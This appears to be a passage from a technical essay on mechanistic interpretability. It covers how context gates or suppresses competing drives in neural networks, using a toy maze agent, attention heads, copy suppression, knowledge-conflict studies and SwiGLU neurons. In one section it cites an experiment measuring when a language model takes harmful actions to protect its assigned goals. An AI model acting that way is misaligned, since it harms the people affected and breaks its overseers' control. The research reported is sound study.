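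Psychologists have had to deal with this problem for decades because they usually don't know the right scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an experiment in which the chance of remembering something falls faster in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of the stored information relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Two imply that people forget faster in that condition, one implies that the rates are equal, and one implies that people forget more slowly.

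An interaction is removable if some monotonic change of scale, meaning one that keeps all the values in the same order, makes it disappear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of the idea 33 years after Loftus's article. Four versions of the fork show which interactions are removable:

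| Effect of the corner cue on the cheese drive | Neither cue | Cheese only | Corner only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Halves it | 0 | +2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Silences it | 0 | +2 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Reverses it, to −1 | 0 | +2 | −3 | −4 | −3 |

Write f for a change of scale. The two cues' effects add on the new scale if

f(both) − f(corner only) = f(cheese only) − f(neither)

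When the corner cue halves the cheese drive, additivity requires the step from −3 to −2 to be as large as the step from 0 to +2. Stretching the low end of the scale can make them equal, so the interaction is removable. When the corner cue reverses the cheese drive, the first step runs from −3 to −4. That step is negative on every order-preserving scale, while the step from 0 to +2 is always positive, so no rescaling can make them equal. This is a crossover, in which the cheese cue pushes toward the cheese in one condition and away from it in the other. Rescaling also cannot remove the interaction when the corner cue silences the cheese drive completely, because the first step is then zero. Loftus therefore counts cases where the two lines on a graph only touch as crossovers.

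Garcia Marques (2014) gives a related rule for designs with two levels of each factor. Of the two main effects and the interaction, the smallest is always ambiguous. In the halving agent, the smallest is the interaction.

This difficulty is easier to resolve in a network than in psychology. Loftus notes that it disappears when researchers know the exact curve, because they can convert their measurements. Softmax is a known curve, so the −1 in the halving agent is a real interaction in the logits. But that interaction could arise without a gate between the drives. Suppose the cheese and corner drives contribute +2 and −5 to a total in some middle layer, and a later layer compresses negative totals, so that −3 becomes −2 and −5 becomes −3. The output would match the halving agent in all four conditions, even though the drives added before the compression. A crossover would rule out this explanation,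 because an increasing curve can't reverse the direction of an effect.

### What three levels of each cue can reveal

With more than two levels of each cue, we can sometimes rule out every additive scale without seeing a crossover. The method comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. In a passage quoted in *Fundamental Measurement*, they describe comparing the effects of pairs "formed from two specified kinds of 'quantities'". The theory gives the conditions that the order of those effects must meet if the two quantities add on some scale.

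Loftus gives two hypothetical sets of numbers to illustrate one such condition, called double cancellation. We can read them as chances of taking the cheese, for three amounts of cheese and three states of the route to the corner. The sets differ in only one number, in the last row.

| Route to the corner | No cheese | Some cheese | Much cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Partly open | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
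| Open | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 or 0.55 |

If the effects add on some scale, each row and each column has a score, and a higher total score means a higher chance. Since 0.70 is more than 0.65,

closed + some cheese > partly open + much cheese

Since 0.45 is more than 0.35,

partly open + no cheese > open + some cheese

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

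closed + no cheese > open + much cheese

The 0.50 in the top left must therefore exceed the number in the bottom right. If that number is 0.40, scores of 0, 3 and 5 for the amounts of cheese and 9, 6 and 0 for the states of the route reproduce the order of all nine chances, including the tie at 0.50. If it is 0.55, no scores can work, even though more cheese still raises the chance in every row and a more open route still lowers it in every column. A graph would therefore show no crossover.

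Noise in real measurements can put two close values in the wrong order. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) presents a statistical procedure for judging whether an interaction is removable, and notes that the lack of one had kept many researchers from using these ideas.

### Designing a test for gating

A sound test starts by varying each drive's cue independently, so that every strength of one cue appears with every strength of the other. In the language-model experiment with goals and harms, the researchers paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, giving 252 conflicts. To measure how much weight the model gives each goal, they asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose, and they asked similar questions about pairs of harms. None of these questions set a goal against a harm, so the scores couldn't already contain the interaction that the experiment was meant to detect.

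The researcher should then read the logits, which show small shifts that a sample of choices would miss. If the experiment uses several mazes or wordings, the researcher should average the log-odds rather than the probabilities. Log-odds of 0 and 6 average to 3, which is a probability of 95%, but the corresponding probabilities average to only 75%. Averaging probabilities can therefore make an interaction appear that isn't present in any single maze.

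The researcher then fits one model without an interaction term and another with one, and uses both to predict combinations that neither has seen. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, the additive model is

logit difference ≈ α + β_G × goal importance − β_H × harm severity

The logit difference is the logit of taking the harmful action minus the logit of refusing. The model has only three numbers to fit, and the experiment tests it on held-out combinations and on goals and harms left out entirely. Testing on held-out cases guards against weights that could fit any set of choices after the fact.

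An interaction term usually multiplies the two cues, so it may not fit a gate that has a different shape. Suppose the cheese cue c₁ and the corner cue c₂ at the fork can each have strength 0, 1 or 2. The cheese drive alone adds 0, 2 or 4 to the log-odds, the corner drive alone adds 0, −3 or −6, and each step up in the corner cue halves the cheese drive's contribution. With both cues at full strength, the true log-odds are 4 × ¼ − 6 = −5. An additive model predicts −2. The formula 2c₁ − 3c₂ − c₁c₂, which is correct when each cue is at 0 or 1, predicts −6. This is closer but still wrong, because the formula removes the cheese drive's whole contribution when the corner cue is at 2, while the gate leaves a quarter of it.

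Several mechanisms may produce the same behaviour, so the last step is to intervene inside the network. For example, log-odds of −2 with both cues could come from either a halved cheese drive or a corner drive strengthened to −4. To distinguish these, the researcher deletes the cheese drive's output while keeping both cues in view. The log-odds fall to −3 if that drive was contributing a halved +1, or to −4 if it was contributing its full +2.

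However, the cheese drive's own activity, rather than the cue, might strengthen the corner drive. Deleting the cheese drive would then also return the corner drive to −3, and the result would look like halving. The researcher should therefore repeat the deletion while holding fixed the outputs of the corner drive and of any later components that might compensate through self-repair.

If the evidence points to halving, we should be able to find a component, absent in an additive agent, through which the corner cue acts on the cheese drive. Setting that component to the value it takes without the corner cue should restore the cheese drive's contribution from +1 to +2, even with the corner cue still present.

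### Adding a third option

Another test is whether a new option changes the odds between two existing ones. Under softmax, those odds depend only on the two options' logits. Suppose the logits at the fork are 2 for the cheese and 3 for the corner, and a third passage opens with a logit of 3. The chance of taking the cheese falls from 27% to 16%, but the odds of cheese against corner remain 0.37 to 1.

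An agent that picks one drive at random fails this test. In the earlier example, one drive has logits of 3, 2 and −2 and the other has logits of −2, 2 and 3. If only actions 1 and 2 are available, averaging the two drives' probabilities gives action 1 a 37% chance and action 2 a 63% chance. When action 3 becomes available, action 1 stays at 37% but action 2 falls to 27%, so the new option reverses the preference between the old ones. If the logits add, the odds of action 1 against action 2 are 0.05 to 1 with or without action 3.

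The new option has to appear in the network's input. Leaving one of the network's outputs out of the softmax can't change the odds between the others, so a researcher who did only that would learn nothing about the drives. If opening a real passage changes the odds, its appearance in the input must have changed the logits of the old options, perhaps by triggering another drive or by gating one that was already active. If the odds stay the same, the original two drives may still gate each other. The halving agent's odds, for example, would stay the same because its log-odds of −2 don't depend on how many other exits there are.

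### False signs of gating

Saturation can produce an interaction at several points in a network. Softmax is one of them. In the goal-and-harm experiment, about 78% of the 252 conflicts had rates of harmful action near 0 or 1, where even a large change in the logits would barely alter the choices. Reading the logits avoids this problem, but they can level off too. If something in the network caps the log-odds at +3, a cue worth +2 raises them by 2 from a starting point of 0, but by only 1 from +2. Rohrer and Arslan show the same effect when a ceiling on the measuring scale makes two equally steep lines appear to have different slopes. Repeating the test with weaker cues helps, because an interaction caused by a ceiling should shrink or vanish when the totals stay well below it.

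When two cues are correlated, a curved response to one can look like an interaction between them. Suppose the amount of cheese, x, and the openness of the corner route, z, are both 0, both 1 or both 2 in every maze. The true log-odds are 4x − x² − 3z, so each extra unit of cheese adds less than the last, but the drives don't interact. In these mazes xz always equals x², so the formula 4x − xz − 3z fits just as well and makes the corner cue appear to weaken the cheese drive. A maze with x = 2 and z = 0 would distinguish the two formulas, since the true log-odds there are 4 and the interaction formula predicts 8.

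Researchers have studied this common mistake. *Interacting With Curves* warns that in realistic situations the usual linear test can find a false interaction every time. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes simulations of 300 scenarios in which two variables had curved effects but no interaction. The linear model did very badly, while models that let each variable's effect curve did well.

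A single cue may also trigger both drives. Suppose either cue turns on the corner drive, which contributes −3 whenever it is on. The log-odds are then 2 − 3 = −1 with the cheese cue alone, −3 with the corner cue alone, and −1 with both. The interaction is −1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = +3. This counts as a cross-gated sum by the definition used here, because the corner drive's weight depends on the cheese cue. But neither drive affects the other. With neither cue in view, turning on the corner drive directly and then adding activity in the cheese drive would show that their contributions add.

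Interventions inside the network can also mislead if they push activations beyond their normal range. Suppose a researcher strengthens one drive by adding a vector of length 40 to a residual stream of length 20, at right angles to it. The stream's length becomes √(20² + 40²) ≈ 44.7, so normalisation reduces every other drive's direct contribution to 45% of its former size. The strengthened drive would seem to suppress all the others, even though it might not do so at the strengths it reaches in ordinary use. It is safer to try several smaller strengths, or to copy in activations that the network produces on real inputs.

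## How does attention let context silence a drive?

The gate was an assumption in the agent whose corner cue halves the cheese drive. Attention in a transformer could produce such a gate in two ways. The corner's token could take attention weight away from the cheese's token, so less of the cheese signal gets through. Or a head could respond to the context by writing a vector that lowers the cheese action's logit.

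### How an attention head works

An attention head multiplies each token's vector in the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head compares that token's query q with the key k of every token it can attend to, including the token itself. Each comparison gives a score:

score_j = q · k_j / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

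a_j = exp(score_j) / Σ_m exp(score_m)

The head then averages the value vectors v_j using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W, and adds it to the residual stream:

write = W Σ_j a_j v_j

If the attention weights stay fixed, the last two steps are linear. Doubling a token's value vector doubles its contribution to the head's output, and the contributions add. Let m_j be what token j would directly add to the log-odds if it received all the weight. If we ignore the shared normalisation, the head's direct contribution to the log-odds is Σ_j a_j m_j, where a_j is token j's attention weight. But the weights depend on the context, because every token's score appears in the denominator of every weight.

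### Competition for attention weight

Suppose the agent at the fork receives its view as a list of tokens. In one attention head, a cheese token has a score of 2 and a plain wall has a score of 0, so the cheese gets a weight of e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88. An open route to the corner then adds a token with a score of 4, and the cheese's weight falls to e²/(e² + e⁰ + e⁴) = 0.12. At full weight, the cheese token would add 2 to the log-odds of turning toward the cheese, and the other tokens' values add nothing, so the head's contribution falls from about 1.8 to about 0.2.

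| Tokens in view | Weight on cheese | Weight on wall | Weight on corner | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Wall, cheese | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | +1.76 |
| Wall, corner | – | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Wall, cheese, corner | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | +0.23 |

The interaction is 0.23 − 1.76 − 0 + 0 = −1.53. If nothing else affected the choice, the chance of turning toward the cheese would fall from 85% to 56%, even though the head writes nothing negative.

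The corner token multiplies all the older weights by the same factor, about 0.13, so the cheese still gets 7.4 times as much weight as the wall. The cheese's weight can approach zero but can't become negative, so reducing it can't make the cheese token push the agent away from the cheese. The reduction also applies to only one head. Another head that attends to the cheese and gives the corner token a low score would contribute almost as much as before.

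Context can also reduce the cheese's weight without adding a high-scoring token. An earlier head might change the current token's query so that the cheese's score drops from 2 to −2. If the wall were the only other token, the cheese's weight would then also be 0.12. Both changes take a single step, whereas many winner-take-all models use repeated mutual inhibition.

### Why attention can't add up tokens

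Because the weights must sum to one, some simple functions are impossible for attention to compute. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, studied transformers that sort texts into two classes. They asked whether the log-odds could be a sum with one term per token:

log-odds = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, wᵢ(tᵢ) is a number that depends only on that token and its position, and b is a constant. They proved that a transformer without positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's position, can't match such a function on every text up to its maximum length. The proof assumes that the maximum length is at least two tokens and that some token has a nonzero weight at a position after the first. Without the second assumption, the sum could depend on the first token alone, which a transformer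 can represent.

The proof uses texts that repeat one word. Suppose each "perfect" adds 1.5 to the log-odds and b is zero. The log-odds should then be 1.5 for one "perfect", 3 for two and 4.5 for three. But in the transformer, all the copies have the same value vector, so attention's average is that same vector however many copies there are. Everything after the attention step therefore receives the same input, and the log-odds don't change. In a deeper network, the copies are still identical when they leave the first layer, so the argument applies to the next layer too.

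With positional embeddings, a network could in principle distinguish the lengths, so the proof doesn't cover most transformers in use. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still couldn't undo the softmax for every possible text. They tested this on ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, which have positional embeddings. The training texts averaged 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary, and the labels came from log-odds that were a sum of word weights. The trained transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared, and adding layers didn't help. Small fully connected networks learned the sum reasonably well.

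The theorem allows the exact sum in the residual stream, which has one term per component. It rules out a sum with one term per token in which no term depends on the other tokens. The cheese token's term in the table changes with the other tokens, since it is 1.76 or 0.23 depending on whether the corner is in view.

The theorem also doesn't imply that two drives must gate each other, because its proof compares texts of different lengths. Suppose the agent's view always has three tokens, each cue replaces a blank token, and all tokens, including blanks, have equal scores. Every token then keeps a weight of 1/3, so the two cues' effects on the head's write add exactly.

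Leemann and colleagues propose a different summary of a transformer's behaviour, called SLALOM, which gives each token a value and an importance. It calculates the log-odds as the sum of the values, weighted by a softmax over the importances. The head in the table has this form, with importances of 2, 0 and 4 and values of 2, 0 and 0. SLALOM is therefore a cross-gated sum in which all the gating comes from competition for weight. When the researchers removed up to ten tokens from reviews, SLALOM predicted the change in the model's output with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

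### Heads that write against an option

Some heads suppress an option directly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-studied example, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7). When the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

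The head attends to the right word because its query reflects the model's current prediction. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" already contains a vector that raises the logit of "love", and the query computed from it matches the key of the earlier "love". McDougall and colleagues checked both the matching and the suppression in the head's weight matrices. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a query that represented a prediction of the token matched that token's key better than any other. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

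McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head did except copy suppression, and this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text. This is unusually strong evidence about a single component, although exactly when the head acts and how strongly remain unexplained. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models but didn't work out its mechanism there.

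This is a form of gating, because the head lowers "love" only if the word is in the text and earlier layers already favour it. But as the self-repair example showed, opposing a drive in proportion to its own strength doesn't make it interact with another drive. The softmax can make drives interact. Suppose earlier layers favour two words from the text, each word scores 2 in this head, and the head subtracts 2 from a word's logit at full weight. If other tokens get negligible weight, each word's logit falls by 1. If one word's score rises to 4, its logit falls by 1.76 and the other's by only 0.24, so strengthening one candidate partly releases the other from suppression.

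Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed such heads through the training of Pythia models. They used the same naming task as Gupta and colleagues, in which "Mary" is the right continuation and "John" is the repeated name. For a period early in training, the models usually preferred the repeated name. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, though its general prediction loss kept falling throughout the period.

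At that point, a set of heads was already copying the repeated name. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts that didn't repeat a name, the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" rose by 0.80. The head that suppresses "John" in the fully trained model was barely active:

| Stage of training | Attention to the second "John" | Direct write to the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
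| Step 2,000 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Most of the increase in attention came within 1,000 steps. After that, attention rose by only a tenth while the head's write grew more than fourfold, so training must also have changed what the head writes when it attends.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied only the mature head's parameters into the model from step 2,000, which raised the log-odds from −0.75 to +0.85. In three sizes of Pythia, the same operation closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the fully trained model. The transplanted head worked with the early model's own activations, so much of the information it needed was already in them. The mature 160M model still preferred the right name in 78% of prompts without the head, so other parts of the model also contribute to the correct preference.

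### Recalled facts against the prompt

The most direct studies of context overriding a learned tendency use prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model has competing tendencies to recall "Apple" and to copy "Google". GPT-2 Small gave the copied word a higher probability than the recalled one in 96% of the prompts.

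Several heads in late layers raised the logit of "Google". Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total push toward "Apple". They attended to "Google" in the false statement and each lowered its logit by about 1.1, rather than promoting "Apple". Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, and the factual share rose from 4% to about 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%. They scaled the attention after the softmax, so no other token lost attention weight, and the gain came from a larger negative write rather than from competition for attention.

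These results suggest that the false statement outweighs the recalled fact in GPT-2 without silencing it. Both answers' logits rise to around 15 by the final layer. Confirming this would require comparing the recall components' contributions with and without the false statement.

Two teams reexamined this work in 2025. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues confirmed that the heads work by lowering the false answer's logit. But only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the stated condition that the model ranks the true answer first when the false statement is absent. After filtering the prompts, they found that the form of the question mattered as much as the heads did. Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 50% without any intervention.

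The heads were also less specialised in a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the strongest copying head and, separately, amplified the two heads that most favoured the fact. The factual share started at 15%, and neither change raised it above 22%. They couldn't tell whether the work is spread over more heads or their method missed the important ones.

### Do the heads suppress falsehoods or copying?

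*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two explanations of the suppressing heads. The heads might reduce the probability of answers that the model treats as false, which is called selective suppression, or of whatever the model is about to copy, true or false, which is called general copy suppression.

To distinguish selective suppression from general copy suppression, the researchers replaced the false statement with the true one, so that the prompt gave "Apple" and then asked for the developer again. They strengthened the same attention entries as before, which should change little if the suppression is selective but reduce correct answers if it applies to copying in general. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% when they multiplied the entries by five and below 70% at ten. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% at ten, and its wrong answers were mostly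 "the" or "also".

In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With the entries multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of those without such a hint. In 45% of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Much of the apparent gain in factual recall may therefore have come from copying the subject's name, since the intervention strengthened suppression only at the false answer's position. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where the share of true answers in prompts without a hint rose from about 30% to about 40%.

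When the researchers instead strengthened random heads in the same layers, with multipliers up to ten, GPT-2 mostly kept giving the false answer. The effect of the chosen heads held when the researchers reworded the two sentences, though its size varied.

For GPT-2, this evidence favours general copy suppression over selective suppression. It also fits McDougall and colleagues' account of L10H7, in which the query depends on what the model is about to output, not on whether it is true. The evidence doesn't rule out some selectivity at normal strength, because multiplying a weight by five or ten can push the model outside its usual range.

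The last step of the contest is additive, in that some heads add to the logit of "Google" and others subtract from it. But the size of the subtraction depends on the contributions it opposes, because the suppressing heads attend to "Google" as a result of earlier components having promoted it.

This account may not carry over to other prompts and models. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favoured the false answer when the answers were locations and the true one when they were languages. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which heads that favour context and heads that favour memory swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Such a reversal is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale could remove. Li and colleagues also found that the effects of several interventions don't necessarily add.

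In experiments on 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the question could change the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. They also placed about 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between a false statement and the question. If competition for attention were the only influence, this text should draw weight away from the false statement and make the model rely on that statement less. Reliance did fall in several models, by as much as 39 points, but in Pythia-2.8B it rose from 29% to 93%, so something else must have outweighed any loss of attention.

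A simpler mechanism may control the balance between context and memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work by Minder and colleagues, who trained models to choose between the two and found a single direction in one layer that acted as a continuous "knob". This direction could act as a shared gate, or it could simply add a constant to the log-odds of following the context.

### When context suppresses recall itself

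In GPT-2, the suppressing heads reduce copying from the prompt. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found a case where context weakens the recall of a stored fact in models that take both text and images. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then present the tower by name or in a picture and ask where it is.

The models often answered from the statement when given a name and from stored knowledge when given a picture. The gap was largest in Gemma-3-12B, which gave the stored answer about a building's country 2% of the time for names and 83% for pictures. The gap varied widely between models and types of question, and was consistently small in Gemma-3-27B.

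Feed-forward layers at the tokens for the name or picture normally help retrieve stored facts. Paraselli and colleagues removed the output of five consecutive layers at a time and measured the log-odds of the stored answer over the prompt's answer. The log-odds fell substantially for pictures but changed much less for names. Recall might always be weaker for names, or the contradictory statement in the prompt might be suppressing it.

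The researchers blocked attention from the name's tokens to the statement, but let other tokens in the prompt attend to it. The log-odds shifted strongly toward the stored answer. When the researchers repeated the block but restored the feed-forward outputs at the name's tokens to their unblocked values, most of the shift disappeared. The statement had therefore been acting mainly through the feed-forward layers at those tokens.

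This result could mean that recall was suppressed or that the feed-forward layers were increasing the log-odds of the prompt's answer. If they were increasing them, removing those layers should have moved the log-odds toward the stored answer, but for names it had little effect. Together, the two results fit suppression better. They are good evidence of cross-gating, because the contribution of one source of answers depends on a cue for the other, and softmax can't create this interaction when effects are measured in log-odds, as they were here.

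For pictures, blocking attention to the statement made little difference. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that the model identifies the object too late for the statement to suppress recall. They tested this by taking picture representations from later layers, where the model has had longer to identify the object, and inserting them at the first layer. The rate of stored answers then fell close to the rate for names. Whether context gates recall therefore depends on whether the model can detect the conflict before the recall layers have run.

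An option can remain active inside the network even when context keeps it out of the output. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention certain concepts and kept only the responses that obeyed. Simple classifiers detected the forbidden concept in the model's activations far more readily than when the prompt didn't involve it, even if the instruction described the concept without naming it. Average attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower than in prompts that asked for the concept, but some middle-layer heads attended to them more. A detectable concept may not affect the output, so measuring a drive's remaining influence would require intervening on its activity.

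## How do gates in feed-forward layers suppress a drive?

In the Gemma experiments, a false statement in the prompt weakened the recall of a stored fact mainly by changing the output of the feed-forward layers. These layers work on each token separately, so attention first has to bring the suppressing cue to the token. A feed-forward neuron can then combine that cue with the drive's own cue, either through a threshold or, in most recent language models, by multiplying.

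### Thresholds

A neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer adds up its inputs, each with a fixed weight, and passes the total through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose a neuron in the cheese drive computes

h = max(0, c − 2s)

where c is the strength of the cheese cue and s is the strength of the corner cue. With the cheese cue alone, h is 1. With the corner cue alone the total is −2, with both cues it is −1, and with neither it is 0, so h is 0 in all three cases. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. The total inside the neuron has no interaction, since −1 − 1 + 2 + 0 = 0. The threshold creates it.

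*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) states that in feed-forward networks, interactions between inputs arise at hidden units with nonlinear activation functions, and later layers carry them to the output. But a neuron that receives both cues may just add them. If the neuron above had a constant of 5 in its total, it would output 5 with neither cue, 6 with cheese, 3 with the corner and 4 with both. The interaction would be 4 − 6 − 3 + 5 = 0, because the total never falls below zero.

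Suppression by a threshold also differs from a gate that halves the drive, as stronger cheese cues show:

| Strength of cheese cue | Output without corner cue | With corner cue, threshold | With corner cue, halving gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The corner cue subtracts 2 from the threshold neuron's total, so the cheese cue affects the output only when it is stronger than 2. Each unit of cheese above 2 then counts in full. The halving gate instead removes half of the drive, however strong it is.

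### Neurons that multiply

A gated linear unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one of them through an activation function, and multiplies the results. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions in transformers, including SwiGLU. A single SwiGLU neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

write = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

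Here x is the normalised residual stream, w_gate and w_in are the two directions the neuron reads, and w_out is the direction it writes.

Suppose w_in · x equals the cheese cue c, and w_gate · x equals 3 − 5s, where s is the corner cue and each cue is 1 when present and 0 when absent. With the cheese cue alone, the neuron multiplies w_out by Swish(3) × 1 = 2.86. With both cues, the factor is Swish(−2) × 1 = −0.24. Without the cheese cue, the factor is zero whether or not the corner cue is present. The interaction is therefore −0.24 − 2.86 − 0 + 0 = −3.10.

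The corner cue turns the neuron's output slightly negative, because Swish is slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs. This reversal makes the interaction a crossover. Doubling the cheese cue doubles the output both without the corner cue, to 5.72, and with it, to −0.48, so a stronger cheese cue can't overcome the gate's suppression as it could with the threshold.

Shazeer compared how well models of equal size filled in missing text. After 524,288 training steps, the prediction error (log-perplexity, where lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A version that multiplied the two sums with no activation function reached 1.648, so the product alone gave most of the improvement. Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 use SwiGLU, and that the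 reasons for its success remain poorly understood.

### What multiplication adds to a layer

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, asked what a network gains if its layers can multiply. An ordinary layer that receives an input x and a context z only adds a weighted sum of one to a weighted sum of the other. A multiplicative layer computes

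f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

In the first term, the context determines the weights on the input. Gating is a restricted form of this that multiplies each entry of x by one number computed from z.

They proved that replacing the linear layers of a ReLU network with multiplicative ones strictly enlarges the set of functions it can represent exactly. Nothing is lost, because setting W to zero gives back the ordinary layer. The gain includes x², which a multiplicative layer computes by taking x as both input and context. A ReLU network's output is made of straight segments, while x² curves everywhere. (The published proof relies on the kinks between segments. Kinks from different neurons can cancel, but the straightness of the segments is enough to prove the result.)

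An ordinary network can still approximate the product of c and s as closely as we like over a limited range. Between 0 and 1, four ReLU neurons can approximate x² to within 0.016, and eight to within 0.004. The network can then build the product from squares, since cs = [(c + s)² − (c − s)²]/4.

For cues that are either present or absent, even the exact gap disappears. If c₁ and c₂ are each 0 or 1, then c₁c₂ = max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1), so a single ReLU neuron supplies the product in the halving agent:

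z = 2c₁ − 3c₂ − max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1)

We therefore can't use the theorem to determine which mechanism produced the four log-odds at the fork. The theorem matters for cues that vary in strength, where the practical difference between ordinary and multiplicative networks is how many parameters they need. When Jayakumar and colleagues trained small networks to a fixed accuracy, the number of parameters needed for gating seemed to grow exponentially with input size in ordinary networks, but only quadratically in multiplicative ones. Addition was easier than gating for the ordinary networks.

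They also put a multiplicative layer at the end of a reinforcement-learning agent trained on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent's memory served as the context, setting the weights that turned that same memory into action scores. The agent matched the best earlier method, at 73% of human performance, without being told which task it was doing. Context-dependent weights can therefore be useful to an agent with many tasks, though this agent had them by design.

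### What gated neurons do in trained models

A SwiGLU neuron can use one drive's cue to gate another drive, but a trained network might use its neurons for something else. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) looked for patterns in the weights of 12 language models by comparing the directions each neuron reads with the direction it writes.

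In a conditional depletion neuron, w_out points roughly opposite to w_in, and w_gate is roughly at right angles to both. The neuron weakens a signal already in the residual stream, but only when something else is present. Suppose the stream contains a cheese signal of strength 2, and the corner cue sets the gate's value to 0.5. The neuron writes −0.5 × 2 = −1, which leaves a signal of 1. A signal of 4 would fall to 2. The neuron therefore acts as the halving gate, even though layers can only add to the residual stream. A conditional enrichment neuron has w_out close to w_in, so it strengthens the signal instead.

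Strengthening was much more common. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, wrote to a direction they also read. Over 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Some other models had many conditional depletion neurons in their middle and later layers. In all 12 models, neurons typically strengthened what they read through w_in in the early-middle layers and weakened it in the last few.

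These counts don't measure how often one drive gates another, because a neuron's two reading directions can detect the same thing. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both responds strongly to (1, 1) and is less likely to respond by mistake than if it read only one. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both readings indicate that "well" is already a likely next word. Its weights classify it as a conditional neuron, but both readings detect a cue for the same drive.

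Another OLMo neuron mostly removes the direction for "again" from the residual stream, but reinforces it when "again" is only weakly present. This reversal comes from the negative dip in Swish, so the dip can matter in a real model. But Gerstner and Schütze chose examples that were easy to interpret, and didn't test the neurons' roles by removing them.

Networks also seem able to learn with gates of quite different shapes. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU, whose gate keeps growing with its input, with MemGLU, whose gate peaks and then falls. Suppressing large gate values in trained SwiGLU models harmed them, but models trained with MemGLU from the start performed almost as well as unaltered SwiGLU models. A trained network can therefore come to rely on a gate shape that other networks don't need.

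### Gates on attention outputs

Designers can also put a gate after an attention head. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's stream X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This gate can turn down the whole output whichever tokens the head attends to, whereas competition for attention weight can only move the head's attention from one token to another.

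They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each and measured perplexity on new text, where lower is better:

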